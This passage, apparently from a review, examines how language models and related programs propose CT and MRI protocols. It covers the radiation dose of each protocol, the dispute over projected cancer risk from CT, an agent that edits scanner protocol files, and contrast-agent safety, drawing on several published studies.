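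The newer models' seemingly low overall figures are hard to compare with GPT-4's result in Cologne, where it matched an experienced resident on heart scans, because the two studies scored protocols differently. Terzis's radiologists could give a high rating to any sensible protocol, while Licu's team compared each sequence with a fixed list. The newer models also had to recall the guideline, because the prompt only named it. One radiologist wrote the cases, drafted the reference and put the questions to the models, and a more experienced colleague approved the reference. Each model answered only once per patient, so the study did not measure how much the models' answers vary.

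In the other 2026 study, the comparison of answer formats by Bahaaeldin and colleagues described above, GPT-5-Thinking with free answers chose the right technique and body region for all 100 requests and the right contrast phases for 95%. It got everything right for only 76%, mainly because it got the urgency right for only 80%. A third-year resident got everything right for 80% of the requests and an unaided first-year resident for 19%.

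The scoring explains part of this pattern. When a model's technique, region or contrast differed from the reference, the radiologists could still accept the choice as reasonable, but every difference in urgency counted as an error. Without urgency, GPT-5-Thinking would have been right for about 95% of requests, a much better result for choosing a protocol. However, the models only had to choose from general categories, such as "abdomen" and "portal venous", not find the matching entry on a hospital's list.

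More capable models will probably make fewer mistakes in reading requests and following long instructions, but beyond some point a higher score may not mean a better scan. The Munich neuroradiologists differed by about one sequence per patient before they reached a consensus, so a model that came closer than that to the final list might only be matching the panel's habits.

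## How protocol choice changes the radiation dose

Scoring a proposal only as right or wrong doesn't measure the extra radiation when, for example, a model proposes a CT urogram instead of a low-dose stone scan. Departments can calculate the difference in dose from figures that every modern CT scanner reports.

### Three measures of dose

The volume CT dose index (CTDIvol) is the scanner's average radiation output in the scanned region, in milligray (mGy). Physicists measure it in a plastic cylinder of standard size, so it is not the dose a particular patient absorbs. With identical settings, a thin patient's organs absorb a higher dose than a large patient's.

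The dose-length product (DLP) is the CTDIvol multiplied by the length scanned. Scanning 45 cm at 10 mGy gives 450 mGy·cm. If a protocol has several phases, their DLPs add up.

Effective dose turns the DLP into one whole-body figure in millisieverts (mSv), which allows for the fact that some organs are more sensitive to radiation than others. The usual shortcut is:

effective dose = k × DLP

The factor k depends on the part of the body. It is about 0.015 mSv per mGy·cm for the abdomen and 0.017 for the chest, the value used in *Increased Scan Speed and Pitch on Ultra-Low-Dose Chest CT* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2024). *Evaluation of central venous stenosis using the lateral thoracic pathway* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a low-dose chest scan with a DLP of 52.5 mGy·cm and an effective dose of about 0.71 mSv, which implies a lower k of about 0.0135. With a k of 0.017, the effective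 dose would be 0.89 mSv. Effective doses from different studies can therefore differ by a quarter because of the choice of k alone, so DLPs are safer to compare.

For the flank-pain patient, the doses for two of the three candidate protocols are based on published figures. *Size matters*, a study of which kidney stones pass on their own, used a low-dose stone scan with a CTDIvol of 4.7 to 4.9 mGy. Over an assumed scan length of 45 cm, that gives a DLP of about 215 mGy·cm. For urograms, *Diagnostic accuracy of single-, tri-, and four-phasic CT urography* cites a Dutch national survey with a median DLP of 708 mGy·cm. The 500 mGy·cm for the single-phase contrast scan is only illustrative.

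| Protocol | DLP (mGy·cm) | Effective dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dose stone scan | 215 | 3.2 |
| Single-phase scan with contrast | 500 | 7.5 |
| CT urogram | 708 | 10.6 |

The urogram's dose varies most. The same review cites Greek reference levels of 992 to 1,252 mGy·cm and an International Atomic Energy Agency survey of 20 countries, where urograms ranged from 740 to 3,618 mGy·cm. The highest value corresponds to about 54 mSv, 17 times the dose of the stone scan.

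### What the protocol's name decides

The protocol a model proposes determines which part of the body the technologist scans and how many times. At the Tokyo hospital where Kanemaru and colleagues tested their model, the routine protocol has one phase (one pass of the scanner), the colorectal protocol two, the urinary tract protocol three, the pancreas protocol four and the liver-mass protocol five. Proposing the liver-mass protocol for a patient who needs the routine one would therefore add four passes, although some of them might cover only the liver.

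Scans for the same clinical question can use different numbers of phases. After surgeons repair a bulging aorta with a stent graft, blood sometimes leaks around the graft, and radiologists look for the leak with CT. *A meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy of dual-energy computed tomography* gives median effective doses of 27.4 mSv for a three-phase scan, 20.0 mSv for two phases and 10.9 mSv for one. The one- and two-phase scans used dual-energy CT, which scans with two X-ray energies so that a computer can subtract the contrast agent and produce an image like one taken without it.

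Part of such a saving can come from the scanner settings. *BMI-Adapted Double Low-Dose Dual-Source Aortic CT for Endoleak Detection after Endovascular Repair* compared a routine three-phase scan with a new two-phase one in 12 patients who each had both. The total dose fell from 10.0 to 6.1 mSv. Lower settings in the arterial phase saved 1.5 mSv, and replacing the contrast-free phase with a computed image saved most of the other 2.4 mSv. A model that chose the two-phase protocol by name would have obtained both savings, but only because somebody had already built that protocol on the scanner.

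### What the settings and the patient decide

The other part of the dose depends on how the department sets up the protocol. The main settings are the X-ray tube's current and voltage. Doubling the current doubles the dose, and raising the voltage increases it more than proportionally. Scan speed also affects the dose. Bae and colleagues scanned 102 patients twice, the second time with a faster rotation and a higher pitch, so the table moved further per rotation. The faster scan gave a lower dose and less blurring from movement, but noisier images.

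Most scanners also adjust the current to the patient's size. In *Evaluation of an in-use chest CT protocol in lung cancer screening*, the mean CTDIvol was 2.8 mGy for average-sized patients and significantly higher for large patients scanned with the same protocol, while image quality was similar. The higher dose is reasonable because X-rays must pass through more tissue in a larger patient.

Differences between hospitals are harder to justify. *International survey in four European countries on diagnostic reference levels* collected doses from 87 CT scanners in Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland for 23 common procedures. The median dose for the same procedure differed up to 39-fold between scanners. A diagnostic reference level is a benchmark for spotting unusually high doses, often set so that three quarters of departments fall below it. Only about a third of the scanners met the survey's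 proposed levels, and 6% met none of them. Scanner age, manufacturer and country made no significant difference, so much of the variation probably comes from how each department sets up its protocols.

According to *Diagnostic reference levels for indication-based CT categories in pediatric CT*, US hospitals used 1.2 to 2.25 times the European dose for children's chest scans, depending on the age group and dose measure. For routine head scans of children under five, US doses were lower than European ones.

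The dose for the same procedure can differ more between scanners than the dose differs between protocols. In the table above, the urogram has about three times the dose of the stone scan, while the dose for a single procedure can vary 39-fold between scanners. A model that always picks the right protocol name cannot correct a stone protocol that the department never set up as a low-dose scan.

### Phases that nobody needed

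Staff often add phases that guidelines do not support. Al Naomi, Aly and colleagues (2020), in *Multiphase abdomen-pelvis CT in women of childbearing potential (WOCBP)*, reviewed scans of 451 women aged 14 to 55 at two hospitals in Qatar. Every scan was justified under the American College of Radiology's criteria, but two thirds of the women had more than one phase. Of the 673 phases these women had, 315 (47%) were not indicated, or about one per woman.

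Portal venous phases were the most common unnecessary phases, and staff added them most often for patients with renal colic, suspected stones or a blocked urinary tract. The study recommends a single pass without contrast for these patients.

Al Naomi and colleagues report a median total DLP of 266 mGy·cm for justified phases and 758 mGy·cm for unjustified ones, or about 4.0 and 11.4 mSv. They describe the second figure as 65% higher, but it is nearly three times the first; 65% is the difference as a share of the larger number. They also found that phases without contrast used about the same dose whether or not a stone was suspected. The department could have reduced radiation by removing the extra phase and lowering the dose of the remaining one.

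An earlier American study by Guite and colleagues, which the Qatar paper cites, found at least one unnecessary phase, most often a late one, in 53% of 500 abdominal and pelvic scans. Both studies judged each phase by applying guidelines to the patient's stated reason for the scan, so some phases that seemed unnecessary may have had a reason that nobody wrote down, like the flank-pain patient's fever.

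A model fine-tuned on past protocol assignments can learn a department's habits. If the department has usually given patients with flank pain a two-phase scan, the model would learn to propose it, and a test against the same records would count the unnecessary phase as correct.

### How many cancers CT may cause

Extra dose matters mainly because radiation can cause cancer many years later. Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, estimated that the 93 million CT scans done in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers. If scanning continued at that rate, CT could account for about 5% of new cancer diagnoses each year.

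The team started with technical records of 121,212 scans from a registry covering 143 hospitals and outpatient centres. For each scan, they simulated the dose to 18 organs, then grouped the patients by age, sex and type of scan. They applied the risk models of BEIR VII, a US National Academies report based mainly on data from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, along with some newer data. They then scaled the results up to the national number of scans, leaving out the 10.6% that probably took place in the patient's last year of life.

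The average is about one cancer per 900 scans, but the risk depends heavily on age. The projection was 20 cancers per 1,000 scans for girls under one year old, compared with 2 per 1,000 for girls aged 15 to 17. Most of the projected cancers were in adults because adults have far more scans. Abdominal and pelvic CT accounted for 40% of the projected adult cancers, more than any other kind of scan.

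A 2009 study projected 29,000 cancers from scans done in 2007. The newer estimate is higher partly because Americans now have more scans and the team had better dose data. It also includes extra phases, which the earlier study could not account for. In the registry, 28.5% of scans had more than one phase.

The projection depends on the linear no-threshold assumption, which holds that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Rath, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Low-energy ionizing radiation and carcinogenesis*, put the risk at about 1 in 100 for 100 mSv and 1 in 1,000 for 10 mSv. At that rate, the stone scan in the table above carries a risk of about 1 in 3,100, and the urogram about 1 in 940. These are averages over people of all ages, so they can be used to compare protocols but not to predict one patient's risk.

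### The dispute over the projection

Many medical physicists and radiologists reject the projection or its size. *Radiation effects of a CT scan on chromosomal aberrations* explains that cancer among atomic-bomb survivors rose roughly in proportion to dose above 100 mGy, but at lower doses researchers can hardly tell the effect from ordinary variation in cancer rates. Most CT scans deliver less than 100 mGy. According to *Risk and Safety in Radiographic Utilization*, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine considers the evidence of harm below 100 mSv unreliable and warns that fear of radiation could lead patients to avoid scans they need.

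McCollough and Millman (2025), in *CT scanning and questions about benefit versus risk*, object that Smith-Bindman and colleagues assumed, but did not show, that CT causes cancer. They also argue that the risk models describe people with a normal life expectancy, while people who need CT are often seriously ill. In a study they cite, only half of the patients who had multiple CT scans were alive two years later. Most radiation-induced cancers take at least five years to appear, so many of these patients would die of their illness first. Moghanaki, Prosper and Aberle (2025), in *Misleading concerns about computed tomography scans*, call it implausible that a critically ill patient and a healthy person have the same risk.

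McCollough and Millman's other main objection is about the benefits of CT. In a study of almost 12,000 operations to remove the appendix, about 10% of patients who had ultrasound turned out not to have needed the operation, compared with 2.5% of those who had CT. An estimated extra cancer risk of 0.1% looks small compared with that difference.

Smith-Bindman and colleagues had anticipated some of these points. They excluded scans in the last year of life and tested the effect of excluding the last two years. This changed the projection less than cutting the organ doses by 20%, which lowered it to 79,900. Raising the doses by 20% increased it to 126,600. The team also assumed that low doses do somewhat less harm per unit than high ones. Several reviews suggest that the harm per unit is the same, which would make the true number higher.

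Studies of children provide some direct evidence on the cancer risk from CT. The European Society of Radiology viewpoint *Balancing patients' benefits and risks in computed tomography* cites data suggesting that the radiation may cause leukaemia or lymphoma within about 12 years in one or two of every 10,000 children who have a CT scan. *Radiation safety and cancer risks in pediatric computed tomography*, a review of large cohort studies, found that cancer risk rose with dose in most of them. The evidence is weaker for brain tumours, because some children may have had scans for symptoms of an undiagnosed tumour. There are no such direct estimates for adults.

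The projection is probably too high for very sick patients. Leaving out the last two years of life does not fully answer McCollough and Millman's objection, because a patient who lives another five years may still die before a radiation-induced cancer could appear. The objection is weaker for people with suspected kidney stones, many of whom are middle-aged and otherwise healthy.

However, the argument about benefits, such as avoiding an unnecessary operation, does not apply to a CT phase that adds no information. That phase adds only risk, however large or small the risk is. McCollough and Millman also say that medical physicists must still fit each scan to the patient's size and clinical question, so the two sides disagree much less about extra phases than about the number of cancers.

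### How a more accurate model can give more dose

A model's accuracy reveals how often it chooses the wrong protocol, but not whether the mistakes add radiation. To find that out, a department can list every kind of confusion, such as a urogram proposed when the patient needed a stone scan. It then multiplies the frequency of each confusion by the difference in dose and adds up the results:

expected extra dose per request = Σ f(i, j) × (D(j) − D(i))

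Here f(i, j) is the share of all requests for which protocol i was right and the model proposed j, D is the typical effective dose of each protocol, and the sum covers every pair of different protocols.

Suppose two models each propose protocols for 1,000 requests, with the doses from the table above. Model A makes 80 mistakes and model B makes 120.

| Right protocol | Proposed protocol | Change in dose (mSv) | Model A's mistakes | Model B's mistakes |
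|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone scan | Single-phase with contrast | +4.3 | 0 | 50 |
| Stone scan | Urogram | +7.4 | 20 | 0 |
| Single-phase with contrast | Urogram | +3.1 | 60 | 0 |
| Single-phase with contrast | Stone scan | −4.3 | 0 | 50 |
| Urogram | Single-phase with contrast | −3.1 | 0 | 20 |

A hospital that compared only accuracy would choose Model A over Model B, although Model A exposes patients to more radiation. Model A is 92% accurate, but its mistakes add 334 mSv to the total dose, or 0.33 mSv per request. Model B is 88% accurate, and its mistakes reduce the total dose by 62 mSv, or 0.06 mSv per request.

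The difference is small for any one patient. Under the linear no-threshold assumption, model A's extra dose would cause roughly one cancer per 30,000 requests. The hospital should also compare each model with its own staff, because even model A could lower the average dose if the staff add needless phases as often as those in Qatar did.

### When a lower dose means a second scan

Model B's dose reduction may not be real, because it proposed a stone scan for 50 patients who needed contrast. If the radiologist cannot answer the question from the images, the patient has to return for the contrast scan. The two scans together deliver 10.7 mSv, compared with 7.5 mSv for the contrast scan alone.

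How much radiation model B saves therefore depends on how often staff have to repeat a scan. Each stone scan done by mistake initially saves 4.3 mSv, but each repeat adds 7.5 mSv, so the mistakes reduce the average dose only if fewer than about 57% of these patients need a second scan. If all 50 needed one, model B's mistakes would add 0.31 mSv per request, almost as much as model A's. If the 20 patients who needed a urogram also had to come back for one, the increase would be 0.53 mSv per request.

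Delayed treatment can harm these patients more than radiation. A patient with an infected, blocked kidney needs treatment within hours, and a scan that misses the infection can delay it. The dose calculation doesn't include this harm, so a department should review each lower-dose mistake instead of only counting it as a dose reduction.

Settings can cause the same problem. A very low dose makes the image grainy, which can hide faint abnormalities. When Bae and colleagues compared their two chest scans, measurements differed more for the faintest lung nodules than for solid ones. A large patient may also need a second scan if the image is too grainy to read.

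### What studies of models have measured

No published evaluation of protocols proposed by a language model appears to have measured radiation dose. Researchers have graded the protocol labels instead. Hall and Yee's accounts of Buckley's abdominal CT study, for example, focus on how many of GPT-4o's proposals were optimal or inappropriate.

Kanemaru and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect on dose. They note that a bad choice of protocol can expose patients to unnecessary radiation, and they graded each mistake by its clinical effect. Of the 800 proposals their model made alone, 738 were optimal, 22 suboptimal and 40 incorrect. They graded a mistake as incorrect if it noticeably compromised the quality of the examination. A needless extra phase usually doesn't compromise quality, so they could have graded a mistake that tripled the dose as only suboptimal.

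Hosseini and colleagues' classifier for chest CT protocols matched the radiologists' consensus in 80% of cases, which was not significantly different from the 83% for the staff's original choices. But for a two-phase scan that looks for clots in the lungs and then at the other tissues, the classifier was right in 4 of 12 cases and the staff in 9. The paper does not report which protocols the classifier proposed for the other eight patients. If it proposed single-phase scans, they would have lowered the dose but might have missed something.

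Hosseini and colleagues also used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the proposals were spread over the protocol list, with higher values meaning a more even spread. The classifier's entropy was 3.75, compared with 3.45 to 3.56 for the four radiologists. The consensus answers have an entropy of about 3.51, calculated from the number of cases per protocol, so the classifier probably used the rarer protocols too often, although the team interprets its higher entropy as a reduced tendency to overuse common ones. Whether that raised the dose depends on which rare protocols it chose, because some rare chest protocols have extra phases and others are low-dose scans.

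Researchers could answer these questions without new scans if they had the full table of confusions between protocols and the hospital's typical DLP for each one. Many departments already collect these DLP values in dose-management software. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Impact of the ESR-iGuide Decision Support Tool*, described earlier, similarly compared estimated doses for a guideline program that suggests types of scan.

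### Models that change the scanner's settings

A model that only names a protocol does not change the voltage, current and other settings that the department's physicists and technologists chose. A program that edits the protocol could change the dose directly.

Kang, Vorberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scan-do Attitude*, built such a program with the scanner manufacturer Siemens Healthineers. It is an agent, a language model that can use other software to carry out a task. A technologist types a request, such as deleting an image analysis step from a protocol, and the agent edits the protocol file that the scanner reads.

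The agent first sorts the request into additions, changes, deletions or anything else. It then finds the relevant parts of the file and writes a plan that includes the exact fields to edit and an explanation in plain language. A person checks the plan before the agent applies it. To add an element, the agent copies and adapts an existing one, because an element written from scratch would be more likely to break the file.

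The team tested the agent on one adult chest protocol with three language models, and GPT-4o did best. They checked whether the scanner's software could open the edited file and whether the edits exactly matched the correct ones.

| Type of request | File opens | Edits exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 89% | 67% |
| Add an element | 80% | 40% |
| Delete an element | 75% | 25% |
| Structured request from another program | 80% | 60% |
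| All requests | 83% | 52% |

These percentages fit a test set of only 23 requests, of which 19 produced a file that opened and 12 were exactly right. About seven files would therefore have opened without containing exactly the edits the team wanted. Such files are more dangerous than files that don't open, because a wrong setting may go unnoticed. Some of the seven may have been harmless, because the scoring accepted only one correct answer for each request.

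Many of the failures came from the agent's limited knowledge of the scanner. In one case, a technologist asked for the overview image, a flat X-ray taken before the main scan, from the side instead of the front. The agent, running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, tried to do this by changing the table direction, which does not work. It also proposed writing the new X-ray tube position into a field for the tube-current profile. In other cases, the agent used values that the scanner does not support in combination with the other settings.

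Newer models are much better at editing structured files than GPT-4o, but they would still need the manufacturer's rules about which settings depend on each other. Kang and colleagues did not measure how often a human reviewer would catch a wrong plan. This omission matters for dose because a wrong setting saved in the protocol file affects everyone scanned with it until somebody notices, whereas a wrong protocol name affects one patient.

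The agent carried out technologists' instructions and did not choose the settings. No published study appears to have tested a language model on choosing the tube voltage or current for a patient. The closest work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying options and receiving a score for each. *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials* (Zou, Fenwick and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained this way to choose settings for finding liver lesions. The study used 63 computer models of patients, so nobody received any radiation.

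For each simulated patient, the program chose among 468 combinations of three voltages, three currents and various ways of computing the images. It received this score:

score = d′ / d′max − λ × (D − Dmin) / (Dmax − Dmin)

Here d′ measures how easily a reader could detect a typical lesion, d′max is the highest value in the training patients, and D is the tube current. The weight λ determines how much the dose counts. The team set it to 0.18, so raising the current from its lowest to its highest value was worthwhile only if it increased d′ by more than 18% of d′max.

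The program used an overview image of each patient, which shows the patient's size and shape. On 12 patients it had not trained on, it achieved 89.7% of the best possible score without simulating any scans of them, and 98.2% when it could simulate eight combinations of settings per patient. Removing the overview image lowered the score without simulation by 10.7 percentage points, so the patient's build affects which settings are best.

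However, the score measures dose only by tube current and ignores voltage, although a scan at 140 kilovolts delivers considerably more radiation than one at 100 with the same current. The program could therefore learn to prefer a high voltage even when a lower one would show the lesion almost as well with less radiation.

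## Deciding on contrast agents

A wrong decision about the contrast agent can harm a patient in two ways. The injection can cause a reaction or injure an organ, or a scan without contrast can miss the disease. Giving contrast is worthwhile when

d × M > r × C

Here d is the chance that the patient has a disease that only a contrast scan would show, and M is the harm of missing it. The chance that the contrast injures the patient is r, and C is the harm of that injury. Doctors rarely do this calculation, but contrast guidelines are a shortcut for it. In recent years, better evidence has mostly lowered estimates of r.

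### Allergic-type reactions to iodine

Allergic-type reactions usually begin within an hour of the injection. Most are mild, with a few hives or an itchy throat, and clear up without treatment. In a severe reaction, the airway swells or the blood pressure falls, and staff have to inject adrenaline at once.

Toia and Pirasteh (2026), in *UW Radiology Contrast Prophylaxis Guideline*, cite rates of 0.2% to 0.7% for immediate reactions and 0.005% to 0.06% for severe ones. They estimate that Americans had about 80 million CT scans a year before the pandemic, 35% to 40% of them with iodine-based contrast. These figures imply between 1,400 and 19,000 severe reactions a year. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1 in 170,000 injections, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *DRAFT RCR Guidance on Intravascular Contrast Media Use in Medical Imaging*, released for consultation in March 2026.

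An earlier reaction to the same class of contrast agent is the strongest predictor of another reaction. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Manual on Contrast Media* (2024) estimates that it raises the risk about five-fold, and the British draft estimates about ten-fold. The manual gives an overall reaction rate of 0.6%, so the flank-pain patient's risk would be roughly 3% to 6%, and most of those reactions would be mild.

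Other allergies matter much less. A shellfish allergy raises the risk no more than any other unrelated allergy, and the American manual advises against withholding contrast because of one. Nobody can be allergic to iodine, which the body needs. But patients' records often list an "iodine allergy" or something similar, and a model that treats this as a reason to leave out contrast would deny some patients a useful scan.

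Advice for patients who have had an earlier reaction to a contrast agent has changed recently. American radiologists used to recommend steroids before the next injection, while American allergists recommended against them. The two professions settled the disagreement in *Management and Prevention of Hypersensitivity Reactions to Radiocontrast Media* (2025). *Contrast Prophylaxis Guidelines* (Toia and Pirasteh, 2026) summarises the resulting rules at the University of Wisconsin. Doctors there no longer have to prescribe steroids after a mild reaction, and the preferred precaution is switching to a different iodine-based agent. The British draft also prefers switching. For patients with an earlier severe reaction, it recommends considering another type of scan first and reserves steroids for certain emergencies.

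A program therefore needs the severity of the earlier reaction and the name of the agent that caused it. An entry that reads only "contrast allergy" gives neither. If the reaction was mild or moderate and the agent is unknown, the British draft lets the department use its usual agent.

### Kidney injury

Iodine-based contrast may damage the kidneys less often than doctors long believed. Early studies counted patients whose kidney function fell in the days after a contrast scan, but did not compare them with similar patients who had no contrast. People who need urgent scans are often so ill that their kidneys would have worsened anyway. Later studies carefully matched patients who had contrast with patients who did not, and many found no extra kidney injury after contrast. Some risk remains plausible because laboratory studies show that these agents can damage kidney cells directly.

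Guidelines use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. It is around 100 in healthy young adults. The risks in the table come from the American College of Cardiology's *Contrast Media in Advanced Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025), and the advice on saline comes from a joint statement by American radiologists and kidney specialists, reported by Imaging Technology News.

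| eGFR | Estimated risk of kidney injury from contrast | Saline drip as a precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | About 0% | No |
| 30 to 44 | 0% to 2% | Only for unusually high-risk patients, at the doctor's discretion |
| Below 30, not on dialysis | 0% to 17% | Yes, unless the patient has a condition such as heart failure |

The wide range in the last row reflects how little researchers know about patients with the worst kidney function. The American College of Cardiology advises caution when eGFR is below 30 but doesn't absolutely rule out contrast. It considers higher values reassuring only in patients whose kidney function is stable.

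Saline may not help much either. The British draft cites the AMACING trial, in which patients with moderately reduced kidney function did no worse after one year without saline than with it. Both groups received contrast, so the trial tested the benefit of saline, not the safety of contrast.

These thresholds have changed. European guidelines lowered the eGFR threshold for precautions from 45 to 30, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *ESUR releases new guidelines on contrast agents*. The American College of Radiology has revised the kidney chapter of its manual since the 2024 edition. A model that relies on its training or on an old document in its prompt could apply an outdated threshold.

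The British draft says that in an emergency, staff should not delay the scan to wait for a kidney test or because of known kidney disease. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases statement on iodinated contrast in CT* describes how the British radiology and emergency medicine colleges weigh the possible kidney injury against the harm of a late diagnosis.

### Thyroid effects

The thyroid gland uses iodine to make its hormones, so a large dose of iodine can disturb it. In people with a history of an overactive thyroid, contrast occasionally causes a harmful surge of hormone, but according to the American manual this is too rare to justify withholding contrast. The manual does advise against iodine-based contrast in thyroid storm, a life-threatening form of the condition.

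Contrast can also reduce the thyroid's uptake of radioactive iodine, which doctors use to image the gland or treat its diseases. The manual suggests waiting three to four weeks after contrast if the patient has an overactive thyroid and six weeks if it is underactive. A model could only take this into account if its input mentioned the planned use of radioactive iodine, and a request for an abdominal scan probably would not.

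### Gadolinium: fibrosis and retention

Allergic-type reactions to gadolinium-based agents are less common than reactions to iodine-based ones. The American manual gives rates for gadolinium of 0.01% to 0.22% overall and 0.008% for severe reactions. A reaction to one class of agent does not predict a reaction to the other.

The most serious known harm is nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, a disease in which the skin and sometimes the internal organs thicken and harden. Gadolinium is toxic on its own, so manufacturers bind it to a larger molecule. In older "linear" agents this molecule is an open chain that can release the metal, while in "macrocyclic" agents it forms a cage that holds the metal much more tightly. According to the British draft, nearly all cases followed the use of older linear agents in patients with end-stage kidney disease, and the rate with macrocyclic agents is effectively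 zero.

The draft therefore recommends that hospitals stop routinely testing adults' kidney function before giving modern gadolinium-based agents at approved doses, even in patients with known kidney disease. Many older rules, some of which may be built into hospital software, still treat poor kidney function as a reason to avoid gadolinium.

The other concern is retention. All gadolinium-based agents leave tiny traces in the bones, brain and other organs, and the older linear agents leave the most. Large population studies have found no neurological harm, but the draft still advises limiting the total amount, especially in younger patients who will need many scans. A model that added contrast as a precaution to every follow-up MRI of a young patient with a long-term illness would go against this advice, even if each proposal seemed harmless on its own.

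### The conflict in the flank-pain case

The flank-pain patient's fever is a reason to give contrast, but the kidney function and earlier reaction are reasons for caution. The rates above allow a rough comparison.

Suppose the patient's eGFR is a stable 38 and the earlier reaction was a mild rash. The estimated risk of kidney injury is at most 2%, and the risk of another reaction is about 3% to 6% with the same agent and probably lower with a different one. The chance of any injury is no more than about 8%, mostly from another rash. If missing an abscess were only as harmful as these injuries, contrast would be worthwhile when the chance of finding one was above 8%. Missing an abscess is much worse than a rash, so the break-even point is far lower, and many radiologists would give a different agent and watch the patient closely.

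The choice is less clear if kidney function is falling, which a blocked, infected kidney can cause. An eGFR calculated from a single blood test is unreliable when kidney function is changing quickly, and the risk from contrast in such patients is uncertain. If the earlier reaction was also severe, there is a strong argument for starting without contrast. The radiologist could add a contrast pass if the first pass did not explain the fever, but this would expose the patient to more radiation.

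Gadolinium cannot simply replace iodine here because regulators have not licensed gadolinium-based agents for CT. The department could use MRI instead, but it shows stones poorly.

A model that reads only the request will propose the stone scan without weighing any of this, and its answer will count as correct if a panel with the full record also decides against contrast. But if the request is to rule out a clot in the lungs, which calls for contrast, the model would propose it even for a patient who had nearly died from an earlier injection, unless the request mentioned that reaction. The British draft asks referring doctors to mention earlier reactions in any request likely to involve contrast, but the flank-pain request shows how easily they can leave them out.

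### The Singapore study

The most detailed test of a model on contrast decisions is *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model*, the Singapore study of MRI requests. The team randomly selected 608 outpatient examinations from 528 patients. Two senior radiologists agreed on whether each examination needed contrast. Two general radiologists, each with two years of experience, then answered the same question separately.

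The model was Claude 3.5, running in a private system so that patient data stayed within the hospital's control. For each patient, it received the request, the most recent relevant clinical note and any related scan reports. It answered yes or no to a series of questions about the patient, and a fixed script applied the hospital's rules to the answers. Any one of five findings counted in favour of contrast:

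- a known or suspected tumour or other localised abnormality
- a known or suspected infection or inflammation
- an injury to a nerve or the spinal cord
- earlier surgery or metal implants in the spine or limbs
- an explicit request for contrast from the clinician

The script classified the examination as needing contrast if at least one answer was yes and the model had not identified kidney failure or another reason against contrast. The table shows how often each decision matched the senior radiologists' decision.

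| Type of MRI | Examinations | Share with contrast | Claude 3.5 with rules | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 206 | 85% | 94.2% | 90.3% | 92.7% |
| Muscles, joints and spine | 203 | 27% | 96.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| Brain, head and neck | 199 | 70% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| All | 608 | 61% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 92.9% |

The model and script together were wrong 34 times, and the two radiologists 48 and 43 times. The difference from the first radiologist was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the difference from the second was not (p = 0.16). A program that always recommended contrast for body and head scans, and never for muscles, joints and spines, would have been right about 76% of the time. All three did much better than this crude rule, and the differences among them were small.

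The senior radiologists reviewed the disagreements and found that the model's advantage came from details in the notes that were missing from the request. The model had identified infection or inflammation in two cases, possible nerve damage in two and earlier spinal surgery in one. At least one of the general radiologists had left out contrast in these cases despite having the same notes. Anyone reading hundreds of requests will sometimes miss a line, so this advantage is plausible.

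However, people had selected the notes by hand. In a working system, software would have to find the relevant entry in what may be years of records, and could pick the wrong one. The team also excluded 27 examinations with incomplete records, which may have been among the hardest. The team acknowledges that both choices could have inflated the accuracy.

The rule about kidney failure works only if the model finds the condition in the text. If the selected note did not mention the kidneys, the script would treat the patient as having no reason to avoid contrast. This probably does little harm with modern gadolinium-based agents, because their risk to patients with kidney disease is very low. Applying the rule to CT would be more dangerous, because the flank-pain patient's reaction might appear only in the allergy list.

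The rule can also be too cautious. In one case, the clinician requested an MRI without contrast to look for recurrent cervical cancer because the patient's eGFR was between 31 and 48. According to the paper, modern guidelines may allow the safest group of gadolinium-based agents at that level. The set-up prioritizes the clinician's request in such cases, which the paper acknowledges could make the scan less useful and require the patient to come back.

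### Contrast accuracy in other studies

In the Berlin study, *Automated MRI protocoling in neuroradiology in the era of large language models*, the models chose sequences and decided whether to give contrast for 100 patients. Without the department's protocols, Llama 3.1 was right about contrast for 77% of patients and GPT-4o for 79%. When the models could retrieve the protocols, these figures rose to 94% and 92%, compared with 88% to 93% for the four human readers. Retrieval probably helped because the right protocol largely determines whether to give contrast.

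Llama 3.1 with retrieval was slightly but not significantly better than GPT-4o at deciding on contrast, and clearly worse at choosing sequences. Most tumour protocols include contrast, so a model can pick the wrong one and still be right about contrast. Contrast accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the protocol is right.

In the abdominal CT study by Sacoransky and colleagues, o1-mini agreed with the two radiologists on intravenous contrast for 92.3% of the 300 requests and on bowel contrast for 91.7%. Outdated advice in the prompt probably explains some of the errors on bowel contrast. Because the models had only the request, the intravenous figure mostly measures how well they matched contrast to the clinical question, and gives little evidence on whether they would have protected a patient with failing kidneys or a previous severe reaction to contrast.

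### Questions about contrast safety

Researchers have also tested a model on the safety guidelines. Health Imaging's *ChatGPT shows 'significant promise' in guiding contrast-related decisions* describes a study in which Michael Scheschenja and colleagues at University Hospital Marburg asked GPT-4 a set of 64 questions about giving contrast, first without and then with a plug-in containing official guidelines.

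The guidelines raised the average quality rating from 3.98 to 4.33 and the average usefulness rating from 4.1 to 4.4. Experienced radiologists judged that 82.3% of the recommendations followed the guidelines closely and another 14% moderately well. Just under 4% followed them poorly, and the radiologists rated several answers "insufficient" or "very bad".

Current models would probably score higher, but they would still need up-to-date guidelines. A model that followed the 2024 American manual would recommend steroids for many patients who have had a mild reaction to contrast, although the 2025 consensus no longer requires them.

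Answering questions is also easier than protecting patients, because a question such as "Can a patient with an eGFR of 25 have iodine-based contrast?" includes the relevant fact. In a hospital, the model has to detect that the eGFR is missing from the request and look for it. A model could answer all 64 questions correctly and still propose contrast for a patient whose allergy was not in its input. A better test would embed the relevant facts in realistic records, omit them from some, and check whether the model requests what is missing.

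### Counting the two errors separately

The Singapore, Berlin and abdominal CT results each give a single accuracy figure for contrast, which combines two errors with different consequences. Two rates would be more useful:

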